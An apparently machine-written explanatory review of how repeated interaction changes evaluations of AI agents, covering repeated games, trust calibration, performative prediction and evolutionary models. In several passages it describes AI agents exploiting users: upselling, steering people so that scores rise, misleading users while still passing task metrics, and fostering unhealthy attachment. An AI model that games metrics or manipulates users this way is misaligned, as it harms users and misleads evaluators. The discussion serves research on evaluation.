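# Evaluating AI agents through repeated interaction with people

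## What repeated interaction means and how games measure it

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal with some independence. For example, it might answer a customer's questions, plan a route, negotiate a price or share a task with a colleague. Most evaluations of such agents are one-shot tests that record a single response or encounter, so nobody can react to what happened before. In ordinary use, people's past experiences with an agent affect how they respond to it later. A shopper who overpaid last month on an assistant's advice may check its next recommendation, ignore it, or start to distrust other shops' assistants too.

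Repeated interaction means a series of encounters with the same agent, or with others of its kind, in which people can use what they learned earlier. An adaptive response is a change in what people believe or do because of those earlier encounters. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a loop in which people's actions can affect what the machine does next, which can change people's expectations and decisions. To observe this loop, a study may have to record both the people and the machine over many rounds or a longer period. Economists have studied similar loops between people since the 1970s, using simple games played for money, and much of the research on AI agents borrows their games and vocabulary.

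### Four kinds of repetition

Researchers apply "repeated", and near-synonyms such as "multi-turn" and "longitudinal", to four different arrangements.

The most familiar kind of repetition is a conversation with many turns. *Socioduality* (2026) cites MINT, a benchmark that gives language models tools and verbal feedback over several turns. Strong single-turn performance on MINT did not guarantee strong multi-turn performance. But turns alone do not make an interaction repeated in the sense used above. If a tester writes all the user's lines in advance, the agent's answers cannot affect them, however long the conversation runs.

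Economists call it partner matching when the same two players play a game together for many rounds. Both players see the outcome of each round, and each can reward or punish the other for past conduct, which gives both a selfish reason to behave well.

When people repeatedly meet new partners of the same kind (stranger matching), they lose most of the reason to cooperate, since a player who cheats won't face the same partner again. They can still learn what that kind of partner tends to do. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports that Duffy and Ochs (2009) compared fixed and random matching between people, and that cooperation rose with experience only when partners stayed fixed. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled many experiments and found that players were 12 percentage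 points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had opened the last one that way, even though they were usually playing with someone new.

Repeated interaction can also mean use over weeks. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) define a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot, and use "longitudinal" only for effects that grow, or appear only, over longer periods. The controlled trials they list run from three to twelve weeks. A good session need not predict a lasting relationship, and *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) treats quality within a session and growth across sessions as separate things to measure. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people use, points out that over days and months users may also change how they think a system works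 and how they use it.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) nested three of these arrangements in laboratory sessions that lasted less than 40 minutes on average. In one condition, participants played seven games with an AI, each made up of several rounds, and chatted with it before every round. The software reset the AI between games to mimic meeting a stranger, so only the human players could remember earlier games.

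### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) applies it to a sales agent on a shop's website. The agent cooperates by offering products that fit the customer's stated wishes and defects by pushing extras or warranties. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the agent and defects by going to a human adviser instead.

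Laboratory games use points instead of products. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine the payoffs. The numbers here come from Anwar and Georgalos's experiment.

| Player's points | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30 | 0 |
| Player defects | 37 | 17 |

Suppose the game lasts one round. Against a cooperating partner, defection earns 37 and cooperation 30. Against a defecting partner, defection earns 17 and cooperation nothing. Defection therefore wins whatever the partner does. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 17 each, although they could have had 30. (Taking turns at exploiting each other would not help either: it yields 37 points per pair and round, against 60 for mutual cooperation.)

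Repetition changes the calculation only if players do not know which round is the last. If they know, both should defect in the last round, as they would in a one-round game. Their choices in the round before cannot change that, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The usual remedy is a random ending, which Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that all players know, called the continuation probability and written δ.

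With δ = 0.80, the first round is certain, the second has a probability of 0.80, the third 0.64, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/(1 − 0.80), or five rounds on average. Game length varies a lot, with one in five games stopping after the first round and about one in nine going past the tenth. A player in any round can expect four more on average, however long the game has already lasted.

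### Strategies

A strategy specifies a player's choice after every possible history. The simplest strategies, always cooperating and always defecting, are unconditional. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but after a single defection it defects for the rest of the game.

While both players cooperate, an observer cannot tell always-cooperate from tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because these plans differ only in how they respond to a defection. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The partner copies the defection in the next round, while the first player returns to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting while the other cooperates. Each averages 18.5 points a round instead of 30. After the same mistake, two grim-trigger players would drop to 17 points a round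 and stay there. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also considers win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same choice and defects otherwise. After a mistake, two players using this plan both defect once and then return to cooperation.

People mostly use simple strategies. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed, always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for the majority of strategies in 15 of 17 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. The strategy of always cooperating was rare.

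### When cooperation pays

Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available in this game, so it gives the lowest continuation probability at which mutual cooperation can hold. Take a player whose partner follows grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns, on average,

30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30/(1 − δ).

Defecting now earns 37 once. From the next round on the partner defects, the best answer is to defect as well, and each remaining round brings 17:

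37 + 17δ + 17δ² + … = 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ).

Multiply both totals by (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if 30 ≥ 37 − 20δ, which gives

δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 7/20 = 0.35.

The numerator is the 7 points a defector gains immediately. At δ = 0.80, cooperating earns 150 points, compared with 105 for defecting.

This assumes that the player knows the partner is using grim trigger. Nobody knows that about a stranger, so the payoff of 0 for cooperating with a defector, which does not appear in the formula, also matters. Economists therefore apply a stricter test called risk dominance. It compares how well grim trigger and always defect do on average against a partner who is equally likely to play either. At δ = 0.80, the average totals for a whole game are as follows.

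| Player's plan | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 150 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 | 95 |

Grim trigger wins by 14 points. For the general threshold, add the two possible totals for each plan and compare the sums:

30/(1 − δ) + 17δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ) + 17/(1 − δ).

The term 17δ/(1 − δ) stands on both sides and drops out. What is left reduces to 13 ≥ 37(1 − δ), or

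δ ≥ (37 − 30 + 17 − 0)/(37 − 0) = 24/37 ≈ 0.65.

When δ is between 0.35 and 0.65, two players who are sure of each other can sustain cooperation, but a player whose partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect should defect. At δ = 0.50, for instance, grim trigger averages 38.5 points against such a partner and always defect averages 44.

The 0.65 threshold has more than one name. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived this stricter critical value from a set of axioms. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, showed that the same threshold implies an equilibrium in "semi-grim" strategies, which cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise otherwise. Anwar and Georgalos list the value, as 24/37, under the name "semi-grim".

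The same calculation can be run in reverse, starting from the continuation probability to find the belief that a player needs. At δ = 0.80, grim trigger is the better plan if the player thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the partner is playing it too. At δ = 0.50, the required chance is 74%. The calculation is the same whether the partner is a person or a machine, but the player's belief about what the partner will do can differ.

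The risk-dominance threshold predicts cooperation between people better than the equilibrium threshold does, but only roughly. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants in 15 studies of games between people. By the seventh game, 14% opened with cooperation where no equilibrium could support it, compared with 49% where one could. When the same data were split by risk dominance, 16% opened with cooperation where it was not risk dominant and 56% where it was. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as often as in one-round games. However, most players defected in some games well above the risk-dominance threshold.

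People respond more strongly to the prospect of meeting again after they have played several repeated games. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a person's first repeated game and by about 61 in the fifteenth. An experiment that lets each participant play only one repeated game, however many rounds it has, will probably understate this response.

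### The trust game, and two meanings of trust

In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at once, whereas in the trust game one player takes a risk and the other can then abuse that trust. In the original version, from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995), the first player has $10 and may send any part of it to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends $6, the second receives $18. The first player then ends with $12 if the second returns $8, or $4 if the second returns nothing.

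A second player who cares only about money keeps everything, so a first player who expects this sends nothing. Yet 55 of the 60 first players in the 1995 experiment sent something, according to EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics. In later experiments, people have played the game repeatedly with the same partner and, in a three-player version, chosen whom to trust.

The amount sent measures trust as behaviour, meaning what a person risks. This can differ from trust as belief, meaning what the person expects the partner to do. Because the experimenter triples the money, the first player profits only if the second returns more than a third of what arrives. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that first players lost money on average in the 1995 study and in many later ones. If people sent money only for the return, they would be repeatedly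 making a bad investment, so Ashraf et al. look to social preferences, such as generosity, for part of the explanation. Someone may also expect a fair return but send little because they cannot afford to lose the money.

Repetition also makes cooperation harder to interpret. A player who cooperates at δ = 0.80 may think well of the partner or may only fear retaliation, and the choice looks the same in both cases. Berg and colleagues ruled out repeated play because reputation and the threat of punishment could have produced the same transfers without any trust. A repeated experiment can't exclude these incentives, since they are part of what it is designed to study. To learn about beliefs, researchers therefore have to ask participants what they expect as well as record what they do.

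### Trust calibration

Trust calibration is how closely a person's expectation of a partner matches what the partner does. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where researchers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises the influential model by Lee and See, in which too much trust leads people to misuse a system and too little leads them to neglect it.

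*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system for monitoring trust during use. It subtracts the machine's estimated trustworthiness from the person's trust and compares the gap with a tolerance. Suppose an AI agent cooperates in 80% of rounds, while Ana expects 95% and Ben expects 60%. Ana's gap is +15 points and Ben's is −20, so with a tolerance of 10 points, Ana over-trusts the agent and Ben under-trusts it. Their average expectation is 77.5%, which is within the tolerance and hides both errors, so an evaluator has to compute each person's gap before averaging.

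Suppose Ben keeps playing until he expects the agent to cooperate in 75% of rounds. His gap has shrunk to −5 points, and he is well calibrated. If the developer then updates the agent and it cooperates in only half of the rounds, Ben over-trusts it by 25 points, even though his expectation hasn't changed. Lee and See use "resolution" for how far trust moves when a system's capabilities change, and "specificity" for how finely trust distinguishes between systems and situations.

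Poor calibration lowers a player's score, and we can use the earlier example to calculate by how much. Suppose 80% of partners play grim trigger, the rest always defect, and δ is 0.80. A player who believes that only 20% play grim trigger is below the 27% threshold, so they defect from the start and average 101 points a game. Playing grim trigger would have averaged about 134. This player still sees most partners open with cooperation and can learn from it. But in the trust game, someone who sends nothing learns nothing about the other player, so excessive caution can go uncorrected for longer than excessive confidence.

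Much of the existing evidence on calibration does not measure what people expect. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers typically vary how trustworthy an AI tool is and count how often users follow it, which measures trust as behaviour. Other studies ask for one overall rating of trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises this approach because calibration is a relation between trust and capability and changes as people learn. Asking people before each round to predict what their partner will do, and comparing that prediction with what the partner does, comes closer to the definition of calibration.

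### Hybrid populations

So far each player has faced one partner at a time. In a hybrid population, people and AI agents interact under the same rules, and players may not know which kind of partner they have. Suppose half the members are machines that cooperate 90% of the time and half are people who cooperate 50% of the time. A player who expects 70% cooperation from everyone will be right about the population average but off by 20 percentage points for every partner. If players can see who is a machine, they can form a separate, accurate expectation for each group.

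Some designs withhold even the individual choices. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants played a repeated public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund. One member of the group was labelled as either a human or an AI. The feedback was anonymous and covered the group as a whole, so participants could learn how much their group contributed but not how much the member with the AI label did.

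## The argument that one-shot tests miss important effects

A one-shot test measures how well an agent does when people first interact with it. The argument against relying on that score is that people change how they treat an agent as they learn about it. An agent's results depend partly on how people treat it, so its score can rise or fall while the agent stays the same. People may also respond differently to different agents, so the agent that does better at first can do worse later. These are claims about how people behave, and any of them can be false for a particular agent and task.

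### The argument in symbols

Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. Let hₜ be the history that a person has seen before round t, including both sides' earlier choices and the payoffs. The person's strategy σ depends on that history: in round t the person chooses action b with probability σ(b | hₜ). If u is whatever the evaluator scores, the agent's expected score in round t is

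Sₜ(π) = E[u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where the agent's action aₜ comes from π and the person's action bₜ from σ(· | hₜ). In the first round the history is empty, so a one-shot test estimates S₁(π). The average over T rounds is

V(π) = (S₁(π) + S₂(π) + … + S_T(π)) / T.

The two values agree if neither side reacts to the history. Otherwise they can differ, because hₜ contains the agent's own past actions, which partly create the conditions it meets later. Therefore, S₁(A) > S₁(B) does not imply V(A) > V(B).

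The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section gives an example. Agent A always defects and agent B always cooperates. Suppose 60% of people cooperate in the first round, and from then on everyone copies the agent's last move. The agents then earn the following points.

| Agent | Round 1 | Each later round | Average over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always defects) | 29 | 17 | 19.4 |
| B (always cooperates) | 18 | 30 | 27.6 |

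A one-shot test puts A well ahead, but B's total is higher after only two rounds (48 points to 46).

This reversal depends on people treating the two agents differently. If they cooperated with both at the same rate p, A would earn 17 + 20p a round and B 30p, so A would win every round even if p changed over time. The reversal also depends on the choice of score. An evaluator who added both players' points would have ranked B first in round 1, by 50.8 to 35.8. Sometimes a better score fixes the problem without more rounds.

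### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem under the name performative prediction. A standard evaluation assumes that the data stay the same whichever model is in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it helped to produce:

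PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, split this risk into two parts. Let φ be the model in use when the evaluator collected the test data. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the brackets is the ordinary test score, and the brackets hold the change that deployment brings about.

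In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here, two models swap rank. Two groups of equal size have a 70% and a 30% chance of some outcome. Model M predicts exactly those rates, while model N exaggerates them to 75% and 25%. Once a model is in use, its predictions shift each group's rate further from 50%, by one percentage point for every ten points between the prediction and 50%. The rates become 72% and 28% under M, and 72.5% and 27.5% under N.

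| Mean squared error (lower is better) | On the old data | Change due to deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.2100 | −0.0080 | 0.2020 |
| Model N | 0.2125 | −0.0125 | 0.2000 |

M scores better on the old data, but N scores better after deployment, even though N's predictions miss the new rates by 2.5 points and M's miss by 2. This happens because N pushes outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A later score therefore isn't automatically fairer, because an agent can improve its results by changing people in ways that an evaluator would not want to reward.

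The 2020 framework also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. It can therefore represent a difference before and after deployment, but not people who go on learning. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one of its cases, the population's behaviour completes a fixed share of its remaining shift in each round. If that share is 20%, a test finds 20% of the eventual shift after one round, 67% after five and 89% after ten. In another case, some groups learn about a new model later than others. Repeated use of a single model can even make the data alternate between two states indefinitely.

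*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the data depend in any way on the whole sequence of deployed models, which is close to the role of hₜ above. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a long-term performative risk, based on the data that result when the same model is deployed at every step.

This literature mostly concerns models that predict. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, extend the idea to agents that act. They call an evaluation static if the distribution of test interactions does not depend on the agent, and dynamic if it does because others adapt to the agent. By this definition, a static test stays static even if the evaluator adds more tasks or more kinds of user. Trivedi and colleagues also expect that the harder an agent exploits past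 patterns, the faster people will abandon those patterns, as they abandon cooperation with agent A in the example. They argue from definitions and from examples in other fields, such as pilots whose flying skills decline when they rely on autopilot. Experiments are still needed to measure how large the effect is for a given AI agent.

### Five rounds with a fixed predictor

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports one such experiment, adapted from Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment about a predictor and two boxes. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The prediction is already fixed when the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. Participants may still take only Box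 B if they think the AI can predict what they will do.

Many people took only Box B in versions that each person played once. In a study with 200 participants, 41% did so when they believed that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. In a second study, with 601 participants, the shares were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15.3% with a random device. Across the two studies, the AI label more than tripled the odds of taking only Box B. Human experts' predictions also had this effect. In hypothetical scenarios about jobs and phone contracts, 26.7% of choices followed the same pattern when an AI made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert did, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

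Naito and Shirado then had 201 new participants play five rounds. After each round, participants saw the prediction, their own choice and the result. They did not know that the predictions were fixed. For 100 participants, the software always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other 101, that they would take both.

Choices stayed about the same in the group with the one-box prediction, but more and more people took both boxes in the group with the two-box prediction. By the fifth round, only 30.6% of that second group still took Box B alone. As a result, the share of choices that matched the prediction rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the whole sample, although the software had not changed.

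The difference between the groups matters more for testing. In the first round, their match rates did not differ significantly, so anyone running a one-shot test would have judged the two predictors equally good. In the fifth round, the two-box predictor was right for about 69% of its group, and the overall figure implies that the one-box predictor was right for about 49%. People's responses alone created this gap, though the ranking did not reverse because the predictors had started level.

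Before seeing each result, participants also estimated how often the AI would match their choice. Their average estimate was 57.6% and hardly moved, which Naito and Shirado describe as stable belief. However, their regression implies that belief fell from about 59% to 54% in the group with the one-box prediction and rose from about 56% to 60% in the other, so the two trends cancel out in the overall average. In both groups, average belief moved towards the AI's actual record.

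There is a simpler explanation for the rise in accuracy than the self-fulfilling prophecy Naito and Shirado propose. In the group with the two-box prediction, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing that round. That was reason enough to switch, whatever they thought of the AI. A group that played five rounds with an equally fixed device and no AI label could have distinguished the two explanations. Naito and Shirado left out a random device because it cannot express a lasting expectation about a person. Instead, they compared the 30.6% in the last round with the 15.3% in the earlier random condition, which used different people who played only once. Under either explanation, a test of only the first round would have given the wrong accuracy for the fifth.

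### Harms that build up through use

The same argument applies to safety evaluations. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on harms such as over-reliance, manipulation and unhealthy attachment to companion chatbots, and identifies three limits in current evaluations.

Most evaluations judge single answers to single prompts, so they can miss two kinds of harm. Compositional harm comes from repeating behaviour that looks harmless each time. If a companion chatbot ends every conversation by asking the user to stay a little longer, a tester who sees this once will probably find it friendly, but a user who hears it every night for months may start to neglect friends. Emergent harm comes from behaviour that appears only after several turns, so a single-turn test never records it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the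 example of language in which a model expresses selfhood, emotion or a relationship with the user, which is disproportionately common later in conversations.

Evaluations also tend to assume that all users are alike. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models' refusals of dangerous requests depend on who appears to be asking, and that models respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. Vulnerable users, or those who treat the chatbot as a friend, may also get different replies. In the notation above, σ differs from person to person, and the agent's behaviour may depend on who the user appears to be.

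Evaluations also measure a model's outputs rather than their effect on people. A classifier can detect manipulative language in a reply, but researchers have to measure the person who read it to find out whether it changed their decision.

These limits call for different remedies. A longer conversation may bring out emergent behaviour without any human participant, and a wider range of prompts may uncover unequal treatment. Only the gap between output and impact requires evidence about people from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues offer three design principles:

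- **Scenarios.** Evaluators should build them around what users want and how they work with the system. A person who delegates a whole task to a model faces different risks from one who asks it to comment on a draft or who chats without a goal.
- **Impact.** Evaluators should write down the path by which a model's behaviour is supposed to affect people, then vary the behaviour and measure the effect. They can measure beliefs and feelings, actions during and after the interaction, or the quality of the work produced.
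- **Participation.** Evaluators should choose between live participants, records of real conversations and simulated users according to the question, since these differ in realism, control, cost and ethical risk.

Ibrahim and colleagues count a test as interactive if it tracks a conversation with a responsive user or measures effects on people over time. A test can therefore meet their definition without showing how anyone behaves on a second visit. They note that current platforms mainly support single-session studies and that the lack of tools for longer studies is a serious gap.

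### How few studies look beyond one episode

In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) selected 50 works from 124 candidates and recorded who adapts to whom in each.

| What the work covers | Works out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nobody adapts (single-shot design) | 23 |
| People adapt to the AI | 12 |
| The AI adapts to people | 8 |
| Both adapt to each other | 7 |

Only 11 of the 50 observe interaction beyond a single episode. Moghaddam and Alipour point out that a single-shot design cannot measure mutual adaptation or the gradual loss of human skills, because both develop over time.

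Moghaddam and Alipour wanted to cover the range of mechanisms, so they stopped searching once new works added no new category. Their selection also includes benchmarks, theory and reviews of other studies. The figure of 11 in 50 is therefore not an estimate for the whole field. Since they were looking for work on adaptive collaboration, one might have expected longer studies to be more common in their sample than elsewhere. A shortage of long studies does not prove that short ones give wrong answers, but it does mean that few researchers have been in a position to check.

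Evaluations with several turns are becoming more common, but in many of them the agent interacts with software instead of people. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, found a growing number of benchmarks where an agent uses websites, apps or other tools. Most of the benchmarks they mapped still score the whole sequence by whether the task succeeded, so an agent that finished the task while annoying or misleading the user would get full marks.

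### When a one-shot test is enough

Xuan and colleagues also defend older tests, whose fixed questions let evaluators compare many models, add up results and repeat the measurement. They do not want every evaluation to become "an expensive simulation by default", and would add interaction only where it is part of the ability being tested.

The comparability of fixed tests is hard to replace. Two agents face identical questions on a fixed test, but in a repeated game they soon face different situations because each has created a different history. Their scores also depend on who took part. Agent A, for example, would keep its lead among people who never retaliate. Trivedi and colleagues accept that a dynamic score describes the agent and the people together, so they want protocols that make scores comparable between runs, systems and groups of participants. They find no existing approach that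 meets this and their other requirements at once.

A one-shot test is also sufficient in several situations:

- The fault is visible in one output. A false statement, an insult or illegal content is a fault whatever the user does next.
- The score does not depend on people's behaviour. If a program has to sort a list correctly, users' growing trust in the agent doesn't change the answer.
- Encounters are truly isolated, so nobody brings experience to the next one. This is rarer than it sounds, because someone who meets an agent only once may have used others like it or heard about it from friends.
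- People do change, but the ranking stays the same. An evaluator who only has to choose between two agents can then use the first-contact scores. To know that this holds, someone must have compared early and late rankings at least once.

*Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that evaluators can rely more directly on accuracy where answers are right or wrong. In subjective matters, they need to know how the interaction shapes a person's judgement and later decisions. But even where answers are right or wrong, accuracy measures only the agent's performance, not how people use its answers. A medical assistant may keep the same error rate for a year while its users check fewer and fewer of its answers, so more of its errors reach patients.

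Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of test. Researchers first run an experiment with people to learn which model behaviours lead to which effects. If the link holds, evaluators can look for those behaviours in single outputs as an easy-to-measure proxy for the effect on people. Suppose a trial over several weeks finds that people stop checking an assistant's work if it sounds certain when it is wrong. Evaluators can then use a static test to count confident errors across hundreds of models without repeating the trial for each.

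This answers much of the cost objection. It also limits the case against static tests, because a test's value depends on whether it predicts later effects, not on how many rounds it has. But a proxy relies on the study that linked it to those effects, and a link found in one conversation may not hold after a month, just as one found among new users may not hold among experienced ones. Developers may also train directly against the test. Trivedi and colleagues describe the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure loses its connection to the underlying goal once a system optimises for it. An assistant trained to sound less certain could still discourage checking in other ways, such as by giving long answers that take too much effort to verify. The count of confident errors would fall while people still checked too little, and only another study with people would reveal this.

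## Mathematical models of populations of people and machines

Studies that follow people through many encounters are expensive and cover only the agents and groups that someone has brought together. A mathematical model is much cheaper. The modeller writes down what each kind of player does and how people change their behaviour, then calculates where the population ends up. The result depends entirely on these assumptions, so a model is most useful for finding out which ones matter and what an experiment should measure.

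Most of this work uses evolutionary game theory, which came from biology, where successful traits spread because their carriers have more offspring. In the social version, successful behaviour spreads because people copy others who do well. To model a hybrid population, researchers usually represent people as adaptive players and machines as players with a fixed strategy.

### How strategies spread

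Three of the four models below use the donation game, a simple kind of prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives up an amount c to give the partner a larger benefit b, while a defector does neither. Two cooperators therefore earn b − c each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns b.

The replicator equation describes how the share of players using a strategy changes in a very large population:

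dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of players who use strategy i, fᵢ is their average payoff, f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population and t is time. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. With only cooperators (share x) and defectors, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. If partners meet at random, both types receive help equally often, but only cooperators pay for giving it. The difference f_C − f_D is then −c, and cooperation dies out. The question for each model is whether adding machines can prevent this.

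The replicator equation doesn't describe how any one person comes to switch. For that, modellers use an imitation rule. From time to time a player with payoff f_A looks at another player with payoff f_B, and copies that player's strategy with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The number β, called the intensity of selection, measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice.

| β | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 point more | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 point less |
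|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

When β is low, people often copy others who are doing worse. In a very large population, this rule leads to the replicator equation with tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2) in place of f_C − f_D. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly linear near zero, so for small β the two equations differ only in speed.

Chance matters more in small populations. If players only copy each other, everyone ends up with the same strategy, possibly a bad one, and nobody can switch, because there is no other strategy left to copy. Modellers therefore let players occasionally try a strategy at random, and calculate the share of time the population spends in each state over the very long run. When they call a strategy "frequent", they often mean that it is common by this long-run measure.

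### Trust that saves the cost of checking

Han, Perret and Powers modelled trust as a decision to stop checking what a partner has done. Their population has 100 players who all copy one another, so it contains no machines with a fixed strategy. The model represents AI through the cost of checking, ε. They argue that this cost is higher with an AI agent than with a person, because the agent's workings are harder to see and it may be designed to hide relevant information.

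Tit-for-tat loses ε in every round because it must check each of its partner's moves to copy it. The new strategy, a trust-based cooperator, starts as tit-for-tat and keeps a tally of the partner's cooperative moves minus the defections. Once the tally reaches a threshold θ, it cooperates and checks the partner's move only with probability p in each round. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat. The model also includes a trust-based defector, which cooperates until the tally reaches θ and defects from then on. The remaining strategies are to always cooperate and to always defect.

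In the standard case, b is 2 and c is 1, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round. A game lasts 50 rounds on average, each check deducts 0.25 points, θ is 3 and p is 0.25. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, tit-for-tat makes 50 checks and loses 12.5 points to checking. The trust-based cooperator checks in the first three rounds and then in a quarter of the remaining 47, so it makes 14.75 checks and loses about 3.7 points.

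A trust-based defector can exploit both tit-for-tat and the trust-based cooperator, but it can exploit the trust-based cooperator for longer. Tit-for-tat detects the first defection immediately and loses one round. When p is 0.25, the trust-based cooperator takes four rounds on average to detect it.

| Over 50 rounds | Tit-for-tat | Trust-based cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Points with a cooperative partner | 37.5 | 46.3 |
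| Points with a trust-based defector | −10.5 | −12.75 |

Compared with tit-for-tat, trust gains 8.8 points with a cooperative partner and loses 2.25 with an exploiter, so it does better unless more than about 80% of partners are exploiters. This threshold falls as the stakes rise, because a larger transaction increases the points lost to exploitation but not those lost to checking. If all the game's payoffs are ten times as large, the threshold falls to about 23%, and if they are a hundred times as large, it falls to about 3%.

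Checking even less often, with p at 5% instead of 25%, raises the gain with a cooperative partner only from 8.8 to 11.2 points, but it lets an exploiter get away with about 18 rounds instead of four.

These calculations compare trust only with tit-for-tat. The full model also includes players who always defect. Han, Perret and Powers found that the trust-based cooperator was the most common strategy as long as the cost of a check was no more than about 0.3. Above that, the population mostly defected. In games averaging 20 rounds, trust did best at medium stakes. At very low stakes, checking cost too much relative to the benefits of cooperation, and unconditional defectors took over. At very high stakes, trust-based defectors took over. Longer games widened the range in which trust succeeded.

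Having trust-based strategies in the population usually raised cooperation. But when checks reduced a player's payoff only slightly and trusting players still rarely made them, exploiters multiplied and cooperation fell below the level that tit-for-tat would have sustained. The model makes the pessimistic assumption that an exploiter has the same threshold θ as its victim, and so always knows exactly when the victim stops checking. A real seller would have to work this out from data about the customer.

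Later models extend this idea. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) reports that checking only occasionally, once trust has reached a threshold, succeeds in a wide range of social dilemmas. *Trust or Check* (2026) puts users and AI developers in two separate populations. This is closer to the actual relationship, since users spend resources to monitor a system and developers decide how safe to make it. In this model, strong penalties for unsafe behaviour make safe development more attractive in the long run, while unsafe strategies can persist or even dominate if enforcement is weak. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that people who sensibly delegate more and more to AI may together reach a state where errors spread and few people can still catch them. The model is a sketch without payoff values, so we cannot use it to calculate how much delegation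 would be too much.

### Helping everyone or only cooperators

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares machines that help everyone with machines that help only people who help others. The "Samaritan" agents always cooperate. The "discriminatory" agents recognise, without error, what a person is about to do and do the same. People play one-round games with random members of the population, so only what they copy carries over from one encounter to the next.

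Samaritan agents always cooperate, and they influence people by example, since a defector looking for someone to copy will sometimes pick a machine. But they also help defectors, so defecting still earns c more than cooperating. Discriminatory agents instead influence people by changing their payoffs, because cooperators earn b − c from them and defectors earn nothing. They provide no example to copy because each one only mirrors the person it meets.

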